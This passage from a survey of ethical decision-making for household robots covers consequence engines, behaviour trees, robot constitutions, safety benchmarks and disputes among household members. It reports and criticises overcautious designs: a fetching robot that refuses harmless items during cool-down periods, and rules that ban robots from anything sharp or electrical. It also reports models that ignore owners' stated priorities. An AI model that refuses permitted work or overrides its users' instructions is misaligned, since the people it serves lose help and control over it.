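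Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, describe a later version that makes such switching less likely. They add an "Ethical Layer" to a robot's ordinary controller. In principle, it can check a goal such as delivering a package, a task such as opening a door, or a single arm movement. They tried it on a Nao robot in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two small tables, one of which they designated as dangerous. A second Nao played the human. About once a second, the robot went through these steps:

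1. It guessed which table the human was heading for from the direction of the human's gaze.
2. It listed up to five places to go: the two tables and three points along the human's expected path. It dropped any place that it could not reach before the human.
3. For each remaining place, it simulated both of them walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other.
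4. It scored the results. If the best place scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, the robot went there.

The human's safety depends on the predicted final distance d from the dangerous table, in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This curve gives 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, meaning the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the table, the action's score is simply that value. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys an order. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the curve's numbers arbitrarily and report that other numbers give similar results.

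The researchers ran four experiments to see whether the robot would follow Asimov's laws, which they used as a demonstration without endorsing them. In the first, the robot's goal was the dangerous table, but with no order from the human, it went to the safe one instead. In the second, the human ordered it to the dangerous table and it obeyed. In the third, the human walked towards danger and the robot blocked the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the human came. In the fourth, the human ordered the robot to the safe table and then walked towards the dangerous one. The robot stopped the human, then carried out the order.

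The published traces show five trials per experiment. Even if all five succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. The conditions were also easy. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots. The human walked at 3 centimetres a second and the robot at 8, so the human moved only 3 centimetres in the second between checks. A running child would cross most of the arena in that time.

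Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part to build. They argue that it needs to be only as complex as the robot's job, and cite a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort while lifting them out of bed. That is reasonable for a robot with one job, but a home robot has many, so its model must cover more situations. For example, a man reading his phone on the way to the fridge is not looking where he is going and may not stop when a robot steps in front of him.

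In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield answers the title's question with "not very." He reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, which is much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered. Winfield counts the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme because it reasons about consequences before acting. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it must follow the rules its designers wrote and cannot justify its decisions afterwards.

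### What a proof can cover

Experiments show only what a robot did in the observed runs. Model checking goes through every possible run of a program to find out whether a stated property always holds. Dennis and colleagues applied it to the consequence engine. The real arena has infinitely many possible positions, so they rewrote the engine for a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The rewritten engine first keeps the actions that are best for the humans, and only then considers the robot's own safety.

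The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove the weaker property that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human.

This held for both humans partly because of the layout. Whenever both moved towards the hole at the same time, the hole blocked the robot from reaching the second one, so it never had to choose between them. Dennis and colleagues point out that a different way of picking the robot's first move would have changed this. The proof therefore does not cover having to choose between two humans, which is the situation in which the e-pucks did worst.

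The program on the e-puck robots added up weighted scores for the robot's distance from its goal and the danger to each party. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* mentions a verification only for this version, which considered all possible actions. The Nao version considers only a sample of them, so even a perfect check of its logic would not show that the sample included the best action.

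The proven property also covers only what the robot believes. If the robot mistakes an open cellar door for a closed one, it can let someone fall down the stairs without violating that property. The proof doesn't establish whether a collision should score 4 or 9. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reviews formal evaluations of ethical machines by their makers, including this work and the Andersons' ethical Turing test. Model checking can establish that a program follows its scores, and a panel of ethicists can judge whether they approve of the results. A home robot would need both, as well as evidence that it perceives its surroundings correctly.

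### A behaviour tree for a robot that fetches things

A robot does not need to simulate a planned action if somebody has already worked out what it should do. In *Good Things Come in Trees*, Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a check for a household robot that fetches objects on request. The check is a behaviour tree, a control program whose steps form branches that the robot visits in a fixed order.

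The robot goes through the tree once for every request. It first looks up what it knows: the last object requested, who is asking, that person's emotional state, and the surroundings. If something is missing, it uses its sensors to find out. It then checks the request against five policies and declines if the request violates any of them:

- **Order of objects:** A request for a dangerous object, such as a knife, starts a 30-minute cool-down period. A request for something mind-altering starts a four-hour one. During these periods, the robot applies stricter checks or refuses some objects altogether.
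- **Emotion:** The robot places the person on a chart of how positive and how intense their feelings are. In the red zone, which mostly means extreme anger, it refuses nearly everyone a dangerous or mind-altering object. Extreme sadness is in the orange zone, where extra checks are meant to reduce the risk of suicide.
- **Type of object:** Depending on the object, the robot may check the person's age, allergies and intended use, or whether an adult is with a child.
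- **Privacy:** An administrator can mark things such as medication or clothes as personal.
- **Context:** The room and the person's spoken answer must fit the object's normal use.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks for a kitchen knife. If he is calm, is standing in the kitchen and says he wants to cut an apple, the robot follows the branches to a list of people who may have the knife, and brings it if household teenagers are on the list. If he is shouting at his sister, the robot refuses, which restarts the 30-minute period.

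Tagging objects as dangerous in advance avoids the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. The robot does not have to consider everything that could happen with a spoon. The tree is also easy to inspect. It distinguishes ten groups of people by age and relation to the household, four emotional zones, roughly three kinds of object and three cool-down states, for a total of about 360 combinations before the more detailed checks. An engineer could test every one.

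Tuttösí and colleagues explain how to test the design in simulation or on a real robot, but they report no tests. Some problems are clear from the rules alone. Teenagers are 13 to 18, while adults must be over 19, or 21 in the United States, so an American aged 20 belongs to no group. The mind-altering category also includes ordinary medicines that people can overdose on, so if a woman asks for paracetamol at noon, the robot cannot fetch her car keys until four o'clock.

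The tree's caution depends on the assumption that people can get an object themselves if the robot refuses. But the designers also want to help people with limited mobility, who may have no other way to reach their medicine. The emotional check could make this worse. If the robot mistakes tears from chopping onions for extreme sadness, it might put the person in the orange zone and question her when she asks for another knife. Designers can correct each problem once they notice it, but the tree includes only the distinctions they have thought of.

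### Rules for a language model

A written rule can cover cases that nobody listed, if the reader understands it. Vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text and produce text, have made it possible to give a robot rules in ordinary English. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large trial at Google, which used 53 one-armed robots in four office buildings over seven months to collect training data from about 77,000 attempts at tasks.

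A vision-language model described what a robot's camera showed and named five objects. A language model then used the description and a list of rules, which the researchers call a robot constitution, to propose tasks. Next, a language model used the rules again to assign each task to a control program or a human operator, or to reject it with a reason. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks.

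The constitution begins with a modified version of Asimov's laws. The researchers removed the ban on allowing harm through inaction, because their robots could do little to prevent harm. They also put self-protection above obedience, because people were likely to ask for things that would damage the robots. Other rules cover specific dangers, such as "This robot shall not interact with objects that are sharp, such as a knife." The robots also had to avoid tasks that involved living things or electrical objects, loads heavier than a book, and anything that required two arms.

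In 64 ordinary scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, and the researchers judged 31 of them unsuitable. The check rejected 17 of these 31 (55%) and also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. Of the 214 tasks that passed, 14 were unsuitable, about one in 15. All 14 came up when the researchers were asking for varied tasks for human operators, and the operators refused to carry them out.

The researchers also set up five difficult scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and removed the rules from one step or both. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were safe.

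| Final check | Model prompted to propose unsafe tasks | Model proposes tasks without rules | Model proposes tasks with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| With rules | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules made a large difference. Without them, a final check did not increase the share of safe tasks. Even with rules at both steps, five of the 30 remaining tasks were unsafe. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt does not guarantee that its instructions will be followed and that people still have to supervise the robots.

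They also relied on conventional safeguards. The robots had emergency stop buttons and paused if the force on a joint became too high. Someone had to keep the robots in sight unless a barrier surrounded them. Staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand, which is impractical in a home, where people use knives and kettles.

The rules would be too strict for most homes. A robot that avoided everything sharp, electrical or alive could not put a knife in the dishwasher, plug in a lamp or help someone out of a chair. A family could relax the rules, but the model would then have to judge which knives and people were safe. It would also need an accurate description of the scene. A rule against tasks involving humans will not protect a toddler behind the table if the description leaves the child out.

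### Testing whether models recognise danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate constitutions automatically from real-world data, so that people do not have to think of every rule themselves. It also introduces the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on images and hospital injury reports. The benchmark measures whether a model that is supposed to stop a robot can recognise a danger, but does not itself stop the robot.

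*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. Models generated its scenes from emergency-department reports and a list of robots' physical limits. Human raters supplied the answers, and the researchers dropped scenes on which the raters disagreed too much.

One part has 319 written scenes, such as a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model must name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would help. Another part has 164 images with rules about the robot's body. For example, a robot that can lift 10 kilograms with each arm must point to the objects it can safely carry. The last part has 287 short generated videos, and the model must find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.

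GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury in the written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. Judging the effect of an action was harder, with a top score of 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the last moment to intervene by an average of 0.75 seconds. Models broke the rules about the robot's body in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often the rules about what a gripper could hold.

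These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably score higher. Their weaknesses with moving scenes and a robot's own body still matter, because a home robot has to deal with both. Smaller and faster models generally did worse. GPT-5-mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. All the models improved when they had more time to "think", but a slower check is less useful when the robot has to act quickly. The researchers also trained models on worked examples of reasoning about such rules, and those models did better than every major model tested earlier.

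In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot by sending commands to other software. The test checks whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls this test necessary but not enough and combines it with two more layers.

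### What companies say they check

Google released a new planning model for robots at the same time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Hansen and Xu also report that it can identify when an important event happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size would be noticeable when filling a cup that is nearly full.

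In Google's approach, the model that plans the work also watches for people. Winfield's team separated planning from checking, so a mistake in the planner does not automatically become a mistake in the checker. But Google does have safeguards below the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that reasons about safety before acting and triggers lower-level protection, such as collision avoidance, when necessary.

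Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each miss one hazard in ten, and their failures are independent, only one hazard in 1,000 gets through all three. But if two layers depend on the same camera, and steam from the stove obscures its view, they fail together. As many as one hazard in 100 could then get through.

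Nvidia, which makes chips for robots, is working on a similar arrangement called Halos. Business Report, citing Bloomberg, says the software predicts people's movements and continuously evaluates the surroundings, so that one system can override another that has misread a situation. Nvidia intends Halos for warehouses and factories first, and "eventually" for homes. The makers of today's home robots describe simpler protections, such as 1X's limit on Neo's force and Tau's use of technicians to keep watch. None of these measures requires the robot to weigh one person's interests against another's.

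*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), a November essay by Google DeepMind staff, imagines a care home in 2036 whose robots detect hazards, generate hypothetical outcomes and select the safest plan in a fraction of a second, much as the consequence engine does for a few straight-line walks. The essay also shows how far off this is. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a year, it would have to act as intended about 99.99997% of the time. Most of the 100 daily mistakes would probably be harmless, such as leaving a pillow crooked, but a check has to catch the few that are not.

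### A pan on a lit stove

Suppose a woman puts a pan of oil on an electric hob, goes to answer the phone and forgets the pan. Her robot is in the kitchen, about to go and vacuum the hall. Vacuuming is harmless in itself, so a check that looks only for dangerous actions would let the robot leave.

| Check | Speed | Would it cover the pan? | What can engineers verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | About a second for five simple options | Only if the simulation includes fire | The choice between simulated results |
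| Behaviour tree | Almost instant once the sensor data is in | Only if somebody has added a branch for it | Every path through the tree |
| Written rules and a vision-language model | Probably a second or more with a large model | Often, if a rule tells the robot to prevent harm | Error rates on test scenes |

The consequence engine has an advantage here because it simulates the outcome of the robot's planned action. If its model includes burning oil, leaving the kitchen scores badly and switching off the hob scores well. But if the model contains only people, walls and holes, as in the experiments, the woman appears equally safe whatever the robot does. The engine then allows every safe action, and the robot leaves to vacuum as planned.

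If someone leaves a hob on in an empty kitchen, Tuttösí and colleagues' tree would not start, because nobody has asked the robot to fetch anything. An engineer could add a branch that makes the robot switch the hob off after the kitchen has been empty for ten minutes. This would be quick and easy to verify, but it would ruin a stock that needs to simmer for three hours. The robot could instead ask first and switch the hob off only if nobody answered.

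AutoRT's constitution would be worse than having none, because its rule about electrical objects keeps the robot away from the hob's controls and, without the clause about inaction, no rule tells it to prevent a fire. With better rules, a vision-language model would probably recognise the widest range of dangers. It might notice a tea towel beside the burner that nobody had thought to include in a tree or a simulation, but no engineer could prove that it always would. By the 3/n rule, it would have to recognise the danger in about 3,000 test kitchens without a miss to show that it overlooks fewer than one in 1,000.

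Speed matters little in this case, because oil usually takes minutes to catch fire. It would matter if a child reached for the handle, and then only a fast check on board the robot would help. A sensible design might use a vision-language model to look for unusual dangers every minute or so, and a short tree for the stove and anyone within reach of it. But the robot may be charging in the bedroom when the oil starts to smoke, and then a heat sensor above the stove would help more than any of these checks.

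## Choosing between competing values in one household

After a safety check, a robot can still have several acceptable actions and no reason to prefer one. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a hallway with water on the floor and a woman crouching against the wall, crying. A household robot could clean up the water so that nobody slips, or it could try to comfort the woman. This is a value conflict, in which each available action serves one human value but compromises another.

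Whether the robot should first deal with the water or keep the woman company depends partly on the facts. The water matters more if somebody is about to walk through it, and less if everyone else is out. The woman may want company, or she may have gone into the hallway to be alone. But two people could agree that there is a one in 100 chance of a fall in the next five minutes, and that the woman wants company, and still disagree about what the robot should do first.

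The Utilibot would base its decisions only on its one user's health, and the Andersons would rely on ethicists' judgments. Han and colleagues measured what current models choose when nobody has decided the answer for them.

### Generating 8,707 value conflicts

Their benchmark contains 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible actions, or about seven per scene. Collecting images from thousands of real homes would have raised privacy problems of its own, so Han and colleagues generated the scenes with AI models, in five steps:

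1. They drew a person from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries, and added one of ten rooms and one of five times of day. One of these people is a 53-year-old woman in a Libyan city who works part time and lives with a parent-in-law.
2. A language model wrote a situation around that person, with a task for the robot, a moment of decision and a list of the people affected.
3. A model proposed 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value, such as dignity, privacy or efficiency.
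4. For each affected person, a model wrote a first-person reaction to every action and noted whether the person supported it, opposed it, had mixed feelings or was neutral. From these reactions, a model then named the value that each action put first, such as "emotional support for the woman in acute distress".
5. An image generator drew the scene as the robot's camera would show it.

The reactions matter because the same action can serve different values. Switching off a light may save energy or help a baby to sleep.

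At each stage, another model answered yes-or-no questions about quality, such as whether a robot could carry out the action, and a single "no" removed the item. Han and colleagues had first tried a five-point scale, but the model scored items 4 or 5 more than 85% of the time. After the yes-or-no filtering, one of them spent about 30 hours checking every remaining image and removed 1,366 with faults such as malformed bodies. Of the 16,000 original scenarios, 54% remained.

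Two of the researchers also checked the filters by judging about 100 samples from each stage. They report agreement as an F1 score, which is 1 when the filter keeps all the good samples and no bad ones. The average score for individual questions was between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the stage. But a scenario had to pass every question, and the F1 score for that overall decision was only 0.68. The filter must have either kept a fair number of scenarios that people would have rejected or thrown away many good ones, but the score doesn't show which.

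### What models choose by default

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2 and InternVL3. Each model received the image, some background and the list of actions, and chose the most appropriate action. It did this five times per scene, with the actions in a different order each time, because models tend to pick options in certain positions in a list.

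To compare the choices, the researchers sorted the actions under ten norms that Li, Milani and colleagues had drawn up for a survey in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). The norms include safety, privacy, efficiency, consideration for people's feelings, security (protecting sensitive information) and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing).

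The researchers then calculated a Bradley-Terry score, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. Each value i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the chance that the model prefers it to value j is:

P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Every choice counts as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the value behind each rejected one. Suppose there are only two values, and safety beats privacy in 80 of 100 comparisons. The weight of safety is then four times that of privacy, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A value's final score is the natural logarithm of its weight minus the average logarithm of all the weights. That gives about +0.69 for safety and −0.69 for privacy, ignoring a small correction that keeps the estimates stable.

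This method does not penalise privacy for being rare, although only 8% of the actions put it first, compared with 27% for safety. In a scene with three safety actions and one privacy action, a model making four random choices would on average choose safety three times and privacy once. Each safety choice would count as one win over privacy, and the privacy choice would count as three wins over safety. Both values would have three wins, so both would score zero.

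Safety and accommodation consistently scored high, while privacy and security scored low in several models. Han and colleagues find the low privacy scores worrying, because earlier research suggests that privacy affects whether people are willing to use a household robot. But a low score for privacy is not necessarily a mistake. If an old man is swaying at the top of the stairs, a robot should not turn its camera away to protect his privacy. The benchmark can't distinguish such scenes from those in which privacy should have come first, because Han and colleagues asked people to check the quality of the data but not to judge what the robot should do.

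### Telling a robot which value comes first

A family that disliked a robot's default could tell it which value to put first. Han and colleagues tested this by instructing the models to follow a particular norm. The models picked a suitable action 65.3% to 79.7% of the time when the norm matched their default, but only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time when it conflicted.

Picking an action at random would have been right about 20% of the time in the conflicting cases, and six of the ten models did worse. If a resident told a robot running one of those six models to put privacy first, the instruction would therefore fail in most of the situations where it was supposed to change what the robot did.

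A model may fail partly because it does not recognise which action protects privacy. But even when the models correctly identified the value behind an action, they followed a conflicting instruction only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time. Replacing the ten broad norms with the detailed values from the scenes helped slightly, raising accuracy in conflicting cases to between 15.9% and 31.2%.

Training helped much more. Han and colleagues fine-tuned one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70% of the scenes and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18.0% to 77.8%, so its small size does not explain the original failure. But the test scenes came from the same pipeline as the training scenes, and the model may partly have learned how that pipeline labels actions. On a separate set of written questions and answers, accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%. At 77.8% accuracy,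 the robot would still ignore the instruction in more than one in five conflicting cases.

Larger models may do better without this training. Eight of the ten models have their size in their names, from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Han and colleagues wanted to include Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but cost and usage limits made a full test impractical. The result still matters for home robots, because one that has to react quickly without an internet connection may well run a small model. The scenes also provide little evidence about quarrels, because 61% of the images show only one person.

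### What people want from a household robot

Li and colleagues surveyed 301 American and 435 Chinese participants online about 15 household situations. Participants rated each possible response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings for four of the situations.

| Situation | Robot's response | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while you are in the bathroom | Barge in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
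| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Someone asks what the robot thinks of an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Grocery order lacks payment details | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past orders | 3.72 | 4.47 |

In the allergy case, both groups gave the highest rating to speaking privately with the owner. Both also preferred a robot that asks for payment details to one that looks them up, so they put data security above efficiency. Ratings also depended on the details of the situation. People were more willing to let the robot enter the bathroom unannounced for a fire than for a burst pipe, and Chinese respondents wanted the robot to be more tactful about a friend's outfit than about a stranger's.

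Li and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt robots to the local culture. Their survey only partly supports this. The Chinese respondents were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans, and 64% of them were women, compared with 51% of the Americans, so age and sex may explain some of the differences between the countries. Responses also varied widely within each country. The American ratings for barging in had a standard deviation of 1.86. If those ratings followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen Americans would differ by about 2.1 points on average, while the American and Chinese averages differed by only 0.8. A robot with an "American" setting could therefore still misjudge what one spouse in an American couple wants.

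Another weakness is that the questions addressed every respondent as the robot's owner. In one, somebody is investigating an accident that the robot witnessed and that may be the owner's fault. The most popular response was that the robot should give evidence only if the owner tells it to (5.40), ahead of always telling the truth (4.71) and giving evidence only when it helps the owner (3.95). An injured pedestrian would probably rank these differently, and the allergic guest might not be satisfied if the robot only spoke privately to the host.

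### Privacy between members of a household

A home robot can compromise privacy by passing information from one resident to another, though people tend to think of privacy as protection from companies and hackers. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, consider social robots a greater threat to privacy and security than ordinary smart-home devices, because they collect a lot of data, resemble people and can act on their surroundings.

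Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, studied this with parents and children at a science museum. Families met Haru, a tabletop robot from Honda, and read stories about a similar robot in a kitchen, a dining room and a child's bedroom. Parents and children first decided separately whether each of the robot's actions was acceptable, then had to give a joint answer. The researchers analysed six families.

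Parents and children agreed on only about half of the questions before they talked, and the children were more likely to say yes. Their joint answers were usually closer to the parents' views, but this depended on the subject. In the bedroom stories, the joint answer followed the parent's 64% of the time and the child's 20%. For homework, it followed the child's slightly more often (44% to 38%).

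Parents did not always want more information. For one story, participants considered whether the robot should tell a girl's parents, if they asked, that she had eaten an extra cookie. A daughter in the study said yes, but her mother objected that "a robot doesn't need to tattle on you." She wanted to hear the truth from her daughter and worried that the robot's version might differ. Another mother said it was the child's business, so a robot designed to assume that parents always want a report would have been wrong about both mothers.

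Keeping a secret can also mean taking sides. In one of the bedroom stories, a child called Sam has a toy car that belongs to Sam's brother, and the robot hears the brother coming. One boy thought the robot should tell Sam to put the car back before the brother arrived. His father thought this was Sam's responsibility, but accepted his son's answer. Neither of them raised the brother's interests, though he might have wanted to know where his car had been.

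All six families refused to let the robot tell a toy company what kind of car Sam wanted. They were less certain about sharing within the home. When parent and child could not agree, they sometimes stamped the line between the "yes" and "no" boxes to mean "maybe", so a simple yes-or-no privacy setting would not suit some families. These answers don't show how common such views are, since they came from only six families, all of whom had chosen to attend a workshop about robots. None had lived with Haru.

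Teenagers may be harder to satisfy than the younger children in these stories. Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Snitches Get Unplugged* that adolescents' privacy concerns about home robots depend on relationships. A boy might not mind if the robot knows that his girlfriend visited, as long as his father doesn't find out. As the title suggests, he might unplug a robot that told his father. An unplugged robot can't watch for fires or falls, which gives designers a practical reason to keep it from informing on teenagers.

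*Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* argues that robot ethicists usually treat privacy as a question of who should have what information, and so overlook other ways a household robot can violate it. For example, a robot that stands in the doorway while somebody gets dressed is intrusive even if its camera is off.

### When an owner, a child, a guest and a cleaner disagree

In a hypothetical flat, the robot's camera runs all day. The owner likes this because she can ask the robot where she left her keys. Her 14-year-old son does not want a record of who visits him. A guest sleeping on the sofa would rather not be filmed. The cleaner fears that the robot will tell the owner how often she sits down.

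The simplest solution is for the robot to follow its owner's settings. She paid for it, and the others know to complain to her. This works well for matters that affect only her. But the camera benefits the owner, while the other three bear most of the burden. The guest can sleep somewhere else and the cleaner can give up the job and its income, but the son cannot move out.

An owner may also have less control than the settings menu suggests. *Business and ethical concerns in domestic Conversational Generative AI-empowered multi-robot systems* (Rousi, Samani and colleagues, 2024) contrasts homes with hospitals, which have plenty of rules and standards, and points out that manufacturers' goals also influence how robots behave. The manufacturer chooses the default before the sale. If the robot's model resembles those that Han and colleagues tested, it will often follow that default instead of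 the owner's request.

A vote would give the others some influence. In this flat, three people would probably vote to switch the camera off. But if the owner proposed to film only the kitchen, her son and the guest might agree, and the cleaner would lose by three votes to one. Suppose filming the kitchen is worth +1 to each of the three and −5 to the cleaner. The total is −2, so the cleaner would lose more than the other three gain together. The robot could add up the strength of people's preferences instead of counting votes, but it would then face Gips's problem of measuring well-being, and everybody would have a reason to exaggerate.

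Majorities can also contradict themselves. In the hallway, the robot might mop the floor, comfort the woman or fetch somebody. Imagine that the owner, her son and the guest rank these as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Mop | Fetch somebody | Comfort |
| Son | Fetch somebody | Comfort | Mop |
| Guest | Comfort | Mop | Fetch somebody |

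The owner and the guest prefer mopping to fetching somebody. The owner and her son prefer fetching somebody to comforting, but the son and the guest prefer comforting to mopping. Whichever the robot does, two of the three would rather it had done something else, and the vote excludes the woman against the wall, who has the most at stake.

Fixed minimum protections would help people who are outvoted or do not own the robot. A manufacturer or a legislator could require the robot to knock before entering an occupied bathroom unless it detects danger, to keep its camera off in a room where somebody is sleeping, and to warn a guest about a likely allergen. Such rules will sometimes override what people want. For instance, the Chinese respondents in Li and colleagues' survey gave a middling rating to saying nothing about the allergy, but they answered as hosts, while the physical risk falls on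 the guest.

Minimum protections can conflict with each other. If the son has a fever, has locked his door and does not answer, his privacy and his safety require different actions. The list should therefore be short and specify which protection takes priority. The protections should also not depend on written instructions to the model, because even the fine-tuned model failed to follow them far too often for a guarantee. A shutter over the lens, or a map that excludes the son's bedroom, would work regardless of the model's output.

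Asking is often the best method when there is time. One action in Han and colleagues' data is to ask the crying woman whether she would like the robot to sit with her. The question takes a few seconds, and the robot can mop while it waits for an answer. Asking also leaves the decision to the woman, who knows most about what she needs.

Asking can do harm, however. If the robot asks the owner whether it may mention her son's visitor, it has already told her about him. People may also say what a more powerful person wants to hear. One mother in the museum study insisted that her son answer first, because she had a strong opinion and did not want to influence him. A robot could similarly ask the child or the cleaner alone before asking the owner. Frequent questions would soon become a nuisance, so the robot would have to remember answers and reuse them in similar situations. "Ask me each time"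 would be a third setting for people who would have stamped "maybe".

The four methods can be combined. A few minimum protections should come first, and no resident should be able to switch them off. If a decision mainly affects one person, that person should make it, so the son decides about his room and the woman decides whether she wants company. The robot can ask when it is unclear whom a decision affects, and use the owner's settings for the rest. Voting is probably best kept for questions like when to vacuum, where nobody has much to lose. In the flat, the camera would stay off in the son's room and near the sofa at night. The owner could still ask about her keys, but not about the cleaner's breaks.

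The owner might reasonably object that she is entitled to know how long the person she pays has worked. Han and colleagues' method could help measure how often such disputes arise, because it records whether each affected person would support or oppose each action. But a language model wrote those reactions, so somebody would first have to check them against the reactions of real cleaners and teenagers.

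### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

Some of the household's members cannot vote or answer questions. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, presents a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids killing harmless or useful insects. An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up beetles and spiders together with the crumbs. Bendel's machine would use a decision tree:

1. If there is nothing in the way, continue vacuuming.
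2. If there is something, check whether it is an animal. If it isn't, apply the rules for objects.
3. If it is an animal, check its size. A cat is too big to be sucked up, but a ladybird is not.
4. If the animal is small and worth sparing, stop and tell the user, who can carry it outside. With some species, the robot could try to scare the animal away.

To recognise a ladybird, the robot would combine a colour sensor, software that measures the spots, and image recognition of the whole animal. Colour and spots alone are not enough, because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted. Bendel also considers a separate container that would collect the insects for release. The robot would then not have to stop, but it might injure the insects. He planned for students to build a prototype in 2017.

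The tree comes with numbered notes that give the moral, technical or economic reason for each branch. The manufacturer could print them in the manual, so that a buyer could see that the robot spares ladybirds and decide whether she agrees. The vision-language models come with no such notes, since no engineer wrote down why privacy should rank below accommodation. But the tree covers only one small decision.

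Bendel calls his moral assumptions crude and does not expect everyone to share them. People who want spiders gone could buy a version of the robot that sucks them up. He answers the objection that moral machines would need an ethics the whole world agrees on by arguing that, in many household situations, only the morality of the residents and owners counts. He adds that the market can supply different machines, as it does with fair-trade and organic products.

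Bendel is right that a moral machine can be useful without worldwide agreement, but his answer assumes that the residents agree with one another. Somebody who dislikes fair-trade coffee can buy a different packet, while a child who is fond of the spider behind the sofa has to live with the vacuum cleaner her father chose. The spider has even less say, though it is the one harmed. Many people would accept that harm to a spider but not to the escaped pet lizard that Bendel also mentions, which may be too badly hurt to get out of the way. A rule to stop for pets therefore belongs among the protections that the owner cannot switch off.

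## Orders, refusals and companionship

People will tell a home robot most of what they want by talking to it. When someone says "bring me the knife" or "I'm lonely", the robot has to comply, ask a question, refuse or offer comfort. The robot's words can do harm even if it never moves, so checking only its planned movements will miss some of its moral mistakes.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

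Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, describe software that decides whether a robot should accept an order. They list five conditions, each in the form of a question that the robot asks itself:

1. Knowledge: do I know how to do it?
2. Capacity: am I physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: am I able to do it right now?
4. Social role: does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
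5. Permissibility: would doing it violate any norm?

Suppose an eight-year-old girl building a cardboard castle in the living room tells the robot to bring her the kitchen knife. Her father is on the phone upstairs, and the robot is loading the dishwasher.

The robot knows how to fetch things, but the kitchen has four knives, and the girl has not told it which one she means. If the drawer has a new child lock, the robot also has to work out whether it can learn to open the lock, who could teach it and how long that would take. Capacity depends on facts about the robot's body, such as whether its gripper can hold a thin handle firmly. Jindal and colleagues found that language models often judge this badly.

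The robot can easily put down a plate to respond to a request, but it lacks the information to judge how urgent the request is. A girl who asks for a blade may want to cut cardboard, which can wait, or she may need it immediately to cut a blind cord that is tightening around her brother's neck. She may use the same words in both cases.

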